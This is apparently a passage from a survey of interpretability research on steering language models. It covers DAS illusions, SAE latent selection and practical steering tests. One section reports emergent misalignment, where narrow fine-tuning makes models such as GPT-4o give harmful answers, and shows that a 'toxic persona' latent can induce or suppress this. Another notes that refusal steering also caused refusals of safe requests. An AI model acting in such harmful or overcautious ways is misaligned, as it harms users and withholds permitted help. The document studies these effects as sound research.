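The direction that combines the first two units equally reads x perfectly, because the first unit does. If x is 1 and we patch along this direction from a run where x is 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

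Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They looked for it in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model names the person who receives a drink. They used DAS to find directions that encode the order of the two names, then replaced the activations along those directions with activations from sentences with the opposite order. If the patch fully worked, the model would prefer the wrong name.

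| What was patched | Fall in the right name's margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part consists of changes that the MLP's output weights cancel. An MLP layer in this model has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the independent directions have no effect. Removing this part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's.

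*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test would also reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to the paper's calculation, patching with the remainder alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

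That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and both remainders point the same way. In this network, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones with or without rescaling.

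Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. They also regard flipping only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the margin is a better measure than flipped answers, because several components carry the signal and changing one may not be enough to change the answer.

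The strongest evidence from GPT-2 doesn't depend on the disputed test. Replacing the whole activation of MLP layer 8 with its value from the other sentence did not move the answer towards the wrong name, but replacing it along one direction did. The layer could contain two signals that normally cancel, in which case the one-direction patch would have isolated one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, because it would have to be true of many MLP layers. Either way, the layer as a whole does not normally pass on the order of the names, so the patch's success does not show which route the model uses.

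The dispute also affects how far one can trust DAS as a standard for judging probes. Emneby and colleagues argue that their birth-year test limits the risk because it copies only naturally occurring values. However, the misleading patch in the three-unit network also copies a natural value along its direction but still produces an activation that never occurs naturally. It is more reassuring that their experiment edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely, and that the penalised probe came within 26 degrees of the DAS direction even though it was never trained on the effects of interventions.

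## Which ways of choosing features predict successful steering

Researchers who want to steer with an SAE must choose from tens of thousands of latents. They can choose based on the text that activates a latent, the words it promotes, or a small trial of steering. These selection rules need different data, and the rules that work best for finding a concept in text are not always the best for producing it.

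### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a common test of how well methods detect concepts and how well they steer with them. It uses 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The descriptions came from automatic labels of published SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses.

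In the detection task, a method scores every token of a new text, and the highest score decides whether the concept is present. Some of the texts are deliberately hard, because they use a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, Gemma answers instructions while the method edits its activations. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

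3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing.

The mean difference was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. The table gives steering scores for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering.

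| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent with the highest AUROC | 0.186 | 0.143 |

In the last two rows, choosing the latent that best separated the labelled examples worked no better than trusting the automatic label. Better detection did not lead to better steering on average, although the two methods may often have picked the same latent.

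### Latents that respond to words and latents that produce them

Labels and AUROC describe only what activates a latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures a latent's activating inputs separately from its effect on the output.

They began with a list of 20 tokens for each latent. The logit lens, a standard tool, applies the model's final step to an earlier activation or direction to see which tokens it favours. For a decoder direction d, the logits are

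W_Uᵀ · LN(d),

where LN is the final normalisation and W_U holds one vector per token. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the list L.

The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are in L. The score is high if a latent is active on "primary" and its direction also promotes "primary".

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent. They then found the token in L that the model ranked highest, with rank r and probability p, and computed

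P = (1 − r/|V|) · p,

output score = P with steering − P without steering,

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. That number is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any well-ranked token, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gains. The method needs no labelled data. At about six seconds per latent, scoring all 16,384 latents at one layer would take about 27 hours on a single graphics processor. Gradient attribution is cheaper, but it estimates the effect of a small edit, while the output score measures the effect of a large one.

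Two latents in Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on a story beginning "She saw a", and strong steering produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Its input score is 0 because the tokens that activate it most strongly are not the ones it promotes. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, while at a higher strength the model only repeated "hair".

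Arad and colleagues then scored 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between usually scored low on both. A few latents scored high on both, but they often produced words that follow the expected one. For instance, steering with a "contact" latent made the model write "lenses".

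The output score measures how much steering with a latent promotes the tokens in L after one prompt. To test whether it predicts successful steering, the researchers steered with each latent after 50 other openings and counted how many of the next 20 tokens were in L. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing only latents from later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so depth accounts for part of the improvement. The test is also somewhat circular, because it counts the same tokens that the output score is based on.

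### How much the filter improved the AxBench scores

AxBench is a more independent test because a judge rates how well the answers express the concept itself. Arad and colleagues ran it on Gemma-2-9B and averaged the scores of latents above various thresholds.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
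| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper describes is relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. The new experiment's scores were already higher than these before filtering, so the filter accounted for only part of the total rise, about 70% at layer 20 and a quarter at layer 31. Compared with the new unfiltered scores, filtering raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

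Arad and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to different instructions or an unstable judge. How they averaged the ratings may also have contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency ratings for each answer. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating across answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. For example, if two answers are rated (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), AxBench's method gives each a 0, while averaging first gives (1, 1, 2) and a harmonic mean of 1.2.

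The filtered averages also appear to cover fewer concepts, because each concept in this test has one assigned latent and discarding the latent discards the concept too. The paper doesn't state how many concepts remained at each threshold. It compares the averages with other methods' published scores on the full set, but those methods might also have scored higher on the remaining concepts, which may be easier to express in a few words. The results support using the output score to recognise latents that steer well, but they don't show that an SAE can match ReFT-r1 on a concept chosen in advance.

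### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revised the AxBench result by changing how latents get their labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the latent was active on more than a certain share of its tokens. They then scored the predictions with

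F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN),

where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. With their settings, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. This strongly favours latents that are active almost only on the right topic.

Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags with enough examples, discarded latents with an output score below 0.001, and took the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair. The resulting latents steered almost as well as the LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Even when Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents by association alone, without the output score, they found the latents "surprisingly causal" of their labels.

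That is good evidence that choosing latents by a strict enough association can find useful ones. But the experimenters searched for tags that some latent matched especially well, whereas a user of AxBench has to steer towards whatever concept is on the list. A tag such as "baseball" is also easy to mention in an answer. The experimenters used the judge's ratings to tune their settings on one layer and seven of the forums, and kept a second layer and four forums out of the tuning.

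An SAE's interpretability only weakly predicts how well it steers. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and co-workers trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers steered only with latents that greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token.

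These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a clearly labelled latent steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE. The selection may also have made the SAEs more similar in steering performance, which would leave less variation for interpretability to explain. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the original link was strongest for SAEs that use few latents at a time. But they could steer both with SAEs that use few latents and with SAEs that use more, which suggests that such sparsity may not be crucial.

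### Correlation with success

In *CorrSteer*, an ICML paper, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) make the strongest case for choosing latents by correlation. They correlated latents with whether the model's answer was correct, rather than with a concept in the input. They ran the model on up to 4,000 examples per task and recorded each latent's activation on the generated tokens. At every layer except the first, they chose the latent with the highest positive correlation with correctness. They then steered the model by adding the decoder directions of all the chosen latents, each multiplied by the latent's average activation in correct answers.

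A second version adds a causal test. It steers with each chosen latent separately on validation examples and keeps only those that raise the score. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B as percentages, with standard deviations over five runs (three for GSM8K).

| Task | No steering | Correlation only | Correlation and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 52.2 ± 0.0 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 54.7 ± 1.2 |
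| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5 ± 0.2 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 2.2 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 | 3.8 ± 0.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 54.4 ± 0.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 ± 0.7 |

Correlation alone produced the gains on MMLU and HarmBench, and validation slightly reduced both. Validation helped on the ambiguous BBQ questions, and on GSM8K it prevented a large loss without producing a gain. The average of 40.3% would result if two runs stayed near 54% and the third fell to around 12%. Cho and colleagues suggest that each step of a long calculation needs different steering, whereas their method adds the same vector throughout. On SimpleQA, the changes are smaller than the variation between runs, which fits their view that steering amplifies what a model can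 already do rather than supplying missing facts.

Validation might have helped more with larger samples. It used about 12 HarmBench prompts and 50 GSM8K problems, so a single answer could change whether a latent was kept.

The validation step also indicates how often a correlated latent helps on its own. A latent passed if it raised accuracy at all, so one with no real benefit could pass nearly half the time by chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, 87 of 155 latents passed across five tasks, ranging from 27 of 31 for HarmBench to 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For most of these tasks, a high correlation with success did not reliably predict that an individual latent would help.

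### What the gain on MMLU consists of

The chosen latents' correlations with success on MMLU ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, well above the 0.07 or so that chance would produce in a search of this size. However, these correlations may reflect the form of the answer more than knowledge. Gemma-2-2B often replied with something other than A, B, C or D, which counted as wrong, and Cho and colleagues report that steering largely fixed this.

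Restricting the unsteered model to the four letters raised its accuracy to 55.4%, almost the same as the steered model's average of 55.5% over five runs. Cho and colleagues conclude that the gain from steering goes beyond format, but they base this on the steered model's 56.3% accuracy in a single run.

They also removed 11 latents whose descriptions concerned punctuation, code or other structure, and steered with the remaining 14, with descriptions such as medicine or chemistry. Accuracy was 55.1%, so most of the gain remained. This doesn't settle the question either, because the descriptions are based on the text that activates a latent and may not describe its effect. For example, the "chemistry" latent could also make the model more likely to answer with a letter.

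As controls, the experimenters steered with random latents and with latents selected after shuffling the labels for which answers were right. Accuracy fell to about 6% in both cases, or 29% when they restricted the model to the four answer letters, where guessing gives 25%. The latents chosen by correlation are therefore much less harmful than arbitrary ones at these strengths. Because the controls damage the model, they can't show how much of the improvement comes from knowledge.

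The gain on HarmBench reflects a real change in behaviour, but steering also makes the model refuse more safe requests. In a single run on Gemma-2-2B, steering at the normal strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60% and refusals of safe requests from 2% to 22%. At double the strength, the model collapsed and refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

The choice of statistic mattered too. On MMLU, mutual information, another measure of association, reached 55.0%, almost as high as correlation, but a method based on Fisher information, which uses gradients, reached only 52.8%, barely more than the unsteered model. The source of the activations also seems to have made a difference. Cho and colleagues adapted three existing methods to use activations from generated tokens instead of the prompt, and report that all three improved. Activations during generation are closer to the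 behaviour that steering is meant to change. Correlation was less useful for choosing latents to subtract. Subtracting one latent that correlated with wrong answers gave no clear improvement, and subtracting one per layer cut accuracy on unambiguous BBQ questions from 75% to 12%.

### Forecasting which concepts and layers will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to predict the effect of steering with a mean difference. At each layer, Billa applied the model's final step to the activation and measured how often the correct next word ranked first. This share, called linear accessibility, requires no training to compute. A value of 0.6 at layer 20 means that the model would give the correct next word 60% of the time if it stopped there.

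Billa measured steering by how much it raised the probability of a chosen target word. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models, peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Across an earlier set of five tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so peak accessibility predicts steering best when the tasks being compared are closely matched.

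Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens cannot detect and steering cannot affect. When Billa excluded concepts with an accessibility below 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three others.

The measure also helped choose the layer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five tasks, but only 0.1% for geography. In one demonstration, steering at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer had no effect. A trained probe did not help choose the layer, because it classified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

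Accessibility does not capture every obstacle to steering. It was 0.50 for gender, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase. For whether a number is odd or even, accessibility was 0.27, but the mean difference barely promoted the word "odd".

The advice to steer in late layers may not extend beyond single-word answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering truthfulness worked well near the middle of Llama and hardly at all near the end. Billa also steered refusal successfully at a middle layer of another model. A late edit can add a particular word directly to the output, but a broader property may need later layers to translate it into specific words, and an edit near the end leaves too few layers for that.

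### Agreement between examples

A mean difference can be misleading if the individual differences point in very different directions. Suppose that adding a concept changes one activation by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3). The mean difference is (1, 0), although neither activation changes mainly in that direction. The cosine similarity between the two changes is −0.8, so a researcher who computed it would see that the mean leaves out most of each change.

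*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) showed that the same vector can steer a model in the intended direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) found that steering worked better for behaviours whose training examples changed the activations in similar directions, and for those where the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated.

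Both measurements are associations, and they can rank behaviours before anyone steers the model. But steering can work without good separation. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness well but barely detected it. Noise in dimensions that later layers ignore can lower both the separation and the cosine similarity between examples.

### Predicting side effects

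Steering with a latent can promote the right concept and still disturb others, as happened when Mueller and colleagues used the latents most correlated with a concept. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict these side effects from properties of the latent alone, including how similar its decoder direction is to those of other latents, how many latents are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction affects the output logits.

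Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured two outcomes, stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average similarity between the change in logits on each prompt and the average change over all prompts. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits. In all four models, a regression on the latent's properties predicted these outcomes better than how often or how strongly the latent is active.

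Duan tested whether the forecasts help select latents by comparing those with good and bad predicted scores on new text. In GPT-2, the latents with good scores were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.5 against 4.0). In Pythia-70M, only stability was clearly better. In Llama-3.1-8B, only collateral spread was clearly better (0.21 against 0.28). In Gemma-2-2B, collateral spread was only slightly lower (0.43 against 0.45).

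The best single predictor also changed between models. In GPT-2 it was similarity to other decoder directions, and in Llama the best predictor of collateral spread was the direct effect on the logits. A researcher would therefore have to steer with a few hundred latents in a new model to fit the regression before using it on the rest. Even then, the regression predicts only how consistent and contained the effect is, so a latent could score well on both and still steer towards the wrong concept.

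### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and co-workers tested whether causal evidence solves the selection problem for factual knowledge. They used causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one layer to see whether that answer returns. Earlier researchers had assumed that the layers with the strongest recovery store the fact and are therefore the place to change it.

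Hase and co-workers edited the weights at different layers to replace one fact with another. The tracing results were essentially no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Some layers were better for editing than others, regardless of the tracing results for a given fact. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. For one of these, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

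Tracing intervenes on the model, but it restores an old answer, which is a different task from writing a new one. An edit at one layer can override information from another, because everything passes through the same residual stream. A causal test is therefore most useful for selecting features when it resembles the planned edit. The output score resembles it because it applies strong steering to one latent and measures the words that result. The validation step in CorrSteer also resembles the planned edit.

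### When association predicts control

No study has tested all of these selection rules on the same concepts and models. The table lists the conditions under which a feature's association with a concept has so far been useful for predicting successful steering.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The latent is active almost only when the concept is present | Latents that Jørgensen and Hansen chose this way steered nearly as well as LoRA | They searched for concepts that suited the SAE; choosing by AUROC did not help Wu and colleagues |
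| The activations come from tokens the model generates | Cho and colleagues raised refusals and scores on bias questions | Much of the gain on MMLU may be a matter of format |
| The same change is useful throughout the answer | Multiple-choice answers and refusals improved | Steering sometimes ruined multi-step calculations |
| The concept corresponds to particular output words | The logit lens predicted steering effects for Billa | The word may already be likely, or the steering direction may not promote it |
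| Examples of the concept change the activations in similar directions | Braun and co-workers found more reliable steering | Similarity also counts dimensions that later layers ignore |
| Later layers can still act on the edited information | Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness near the middle of Llama but hardly at all near the end | Late layers can be best for single-word answers |

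## Attempts to put readable features to practical use

Some researchers start from a practical problem, such as a model that misses medical emergencies. They look for the missing information in the model's activations, use it to steer the model, and measure whether the problem shrinks. Most of these attempts achieved little, but a few changed behaviour substantially.

### Social bias and political opinions

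Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test of this kind, examined 29 SAE latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about social bias or political views. The researchers steered with one latent at a time and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

Some latents had the expected effect but also affected other topics. Moving the latent for anti-abortion views from its lowest to its highest setting raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9%. A latent that responded to discussions of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

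The most likely cause is that the researchers chose latents by the text that activated them, not by their effect on answers. Amplifying a "gender bias" latent may make the model bring gender into questions where it is irrelevant, which the test counts as bias. Two other latents, for neutrality and multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories with little or no loss of accuracy.

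*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* later found that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

### Missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 45% of the hazards, but linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

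The gap between those figures is misleading. The 45% comes from a keyword search that missed some relevant advice in the model's answers, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the figure to 73%. The probe's score may also reflect who wrote the cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real patient messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

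The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts a user can set by hand. In Qwen, the researchers set 20 SAE latents to the average values they took on hazards the model had caught. They also steered at layers 22 and 23 along the mean difference between caught and missed hazards. The table gives the main results.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
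|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: mean difference, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: mean difference, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

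In Steerling, nearly all concept values were already close to zero, so setting them to zero should have changed little. Many of the changed answers may be random variation, because the model sampled its baseline answers. It flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards, so a second set of answers with the same flag rate but unrelated to the first would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the catches. These figures are not far from the measured rates.

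The SAE latents had no effect, even at twice their usual values, although 3,695 latents were significantly associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But complete compensation would be surprising, since random directions changed answers when added at a later layer. The edit may also have been too small, because it set only 20 latents, while an average of 1,455 were active on each token.

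The mean difference at layer 23 was a partial success, correcting 15 more hazards than it lost. But at a strength of 1, it did no better than a random direction. The researchers also computed it from the same cases they tested it on, and the counts leave out any extra false alarms on harmless cases.

### Medical questions that a model usually gets right

A model might fail to correct an answer because it doesn't have the right one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) largely avoids this problem by studying errors on questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls these errors "overthinking" because they occur in long chains of reasoning.

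A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but the signal is weak, since always guessing the more common class would be right 66.7% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the body gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where chance is 50%. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers better, with 81.5% accuracy.

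None of the 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Vectors matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −2.8 to +2.4, so a small benefit remains possible. Steering with the component common to all types of error cut accuracy by 12.1 points. The edits were strong enough to change 38–56% of answers in the conditions that Liu examined in detail.

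The most likely cause is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for its reasoning. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect on average. The signal in finished answers may also be a result of the mistake, in which case changing it would not prevent the mistake. At the end of the question, before the model had begun its answer, a probe was right only 54.4% of the time, where chance was 50%.

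Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to compute a different edit for each activation. These edits raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but used ten times as much compute.

Probes were more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. Keeping only the 60% of answers that a correctness probe scored highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points. This requires only that the probe's score correlate with correctness, because it doesn't change the answers.

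### Bets after gains and losses

People tend to take more risks after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold, than after a settled one. Economists call this the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish open from settled outcomes and whether the distinction affects their choices.

In Gemma 3 4B, a direction computed as the mean difference between settled and open outcomes ranked 91% of new prompt pairs correctly. The researchers then added this direction at the final token of 648 prompts that asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the direction, so it did not control the bets.

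Walsh and Barkett think the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but has little connection to the process that picks the numbers. There may also have been no such connection to strengthen. In their tests without steering, pooled across 25 models, the models bet more after larger settled losses, whereas people bet less after settled losses. The steering experiment covered only one layer of one model, and edits at other layers or tokens might work better.

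### Errors in speech recognition

Speech recognition systems make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, 2026) tried to reduce these gaps in Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Probes predicted a speaker's sex with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.94, averaged over the two classes, where chance is 0.5. They predicted accent and age less well, but above chance. The researchers then steered the activations for recordings from a group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer.

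The largest improvement came from steering Spanish speakers' recordings towards those of English speakers in HuBERT. The word error rate fell from 11.96% to 11.27%, which closed only 0.68 points of an 8.66-point gap. This may be an overestimate, because there were only 36 Spanish recordings and the researchers chose this setting after an exploratory search. In 22 follow-up runs, nine settings had a reduction whose uncertainty interval excluded zero, and all the reductions were below 0.7 points.

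Changing a probe's output did not guarantee better speech recognition. In one Wav2Vec2 setting, steering men's recordings towards women's raised the share that a probe labelled female from 8% to nearly 100% at the next layer. The shift had disappeared by the final layer, and the recognition error rate rose by 0.12 points, which could be due to chance.

Probe accuracy also did not consistently identify the best layer to steer. Across layers, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004 for sex in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT. The probe was therefore a useful guide for age in HuBERT, but even there steering closed only 0.44 points of a 9.87-point gap.

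The label that a probe reads probably does not cause the errors. Groups of speakers can also differ in recording quality, speaking rate and what they say. The method adds the same vector throughout a recording, but the errors occur on particular words.

### Personas behind harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to look for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

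They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that produced the most harmful behaviour while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering in the opposite direction with these ten reduced harmful behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It ranked only tenth by increase in activation, and none of the nine latents above it made the final list. The ranking was still informative, since four of the final ten were among the top 100, whereas ten chosen at random from the 1,000 would include one on average. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, so it was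 useful for both detection and control.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. The harmful behaviour was already known and simple to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also compared a model before and after fine-tuning, rather than comparing two kinds of text. The fine-tuning caused the change in behaviour, so features that changed at the same time are plausible causes, though some may be side effects. Steering may not be the most practical remedy, since further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

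In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open models. They picked about 30 candidate latents per model by reading descriptions of the latents whose activations had changed most. Steering with about 20% of the candidates produced emergent misalignment. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers harmful, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

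The size of the change in a latent's activation did not predict its steering effect, but the descriptions did help. In three of the models, steering with the chosen latents produced harmful answers at average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.2% or less for random latents from the same pool. However, in Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that most strongly induced misalignment did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned models.

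### True answers and social events in stories

Steering has repeatedly changed whether models refuse requests, including in Liu's experiments, which used refusal to check that the code worked. Two further experiments had some success with targets that are harder to classify.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In 11 models, the probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. In six of those models, the researchers then steered along the probe's direction, towards correct answers in one condition and towards incorrect answers in the other. The error rates in the two conditions differed by 2.8 to 10 percentage points.

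Qwen2-7B was wrong 56% of the time without steering, 52% when steered towards correct answers and 61% when steered away from them. The difference between the two steered results was 9.1 points, but steering towards correct answers reduced errors by only about four points compared with no steering. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one point, so the effect was specific to the probe's direction. Whether steering would reduce errors on other kinds of question is unknown, because the tests used only TruthfulQA and probes trained on it often did little better than chance on other datasets.

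In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often stories include social events, such as a friendship forming or breaking down. Probes could predict the next event's type before the model wrote it. In a pilot experiment, steering OLMo-3.1-32B along a probe direction raised or lowered the share of social events as intended. In a larger follow-up, steering at the second-highest strength raised the share by 17 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other.

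The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, although its probes predicted event types at least as well. Weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering in either direction reduced the share of social events and made most stories degenerate, while random edits of the same length did not. Steering along the probe's direction therefore had a strong effect on Gemma without controlling the type of event. Jung and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the models themselves or from details such as the choice of layer, but two models are too few to tell.

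### Possible differences between successes and failures

These experiments used different models, methods and measures, so any explanation of why some worked better than others is only a hypothesis. The table compares them on two factors that might explain the differences: what steering had to change, and whether the researchers tested candidate features by intervention before choosing which to use.

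| Study | What steering had to change | Testing by intervention before selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful personas | 1,000 latents | Strong effects in both directions |
| Vetter and colleagues | Harmful personas | About 30 latents per model | About 20% of candidates worked |
| Cho and colleagues | Misconceptions in answers | None before the main test | Modest effect |
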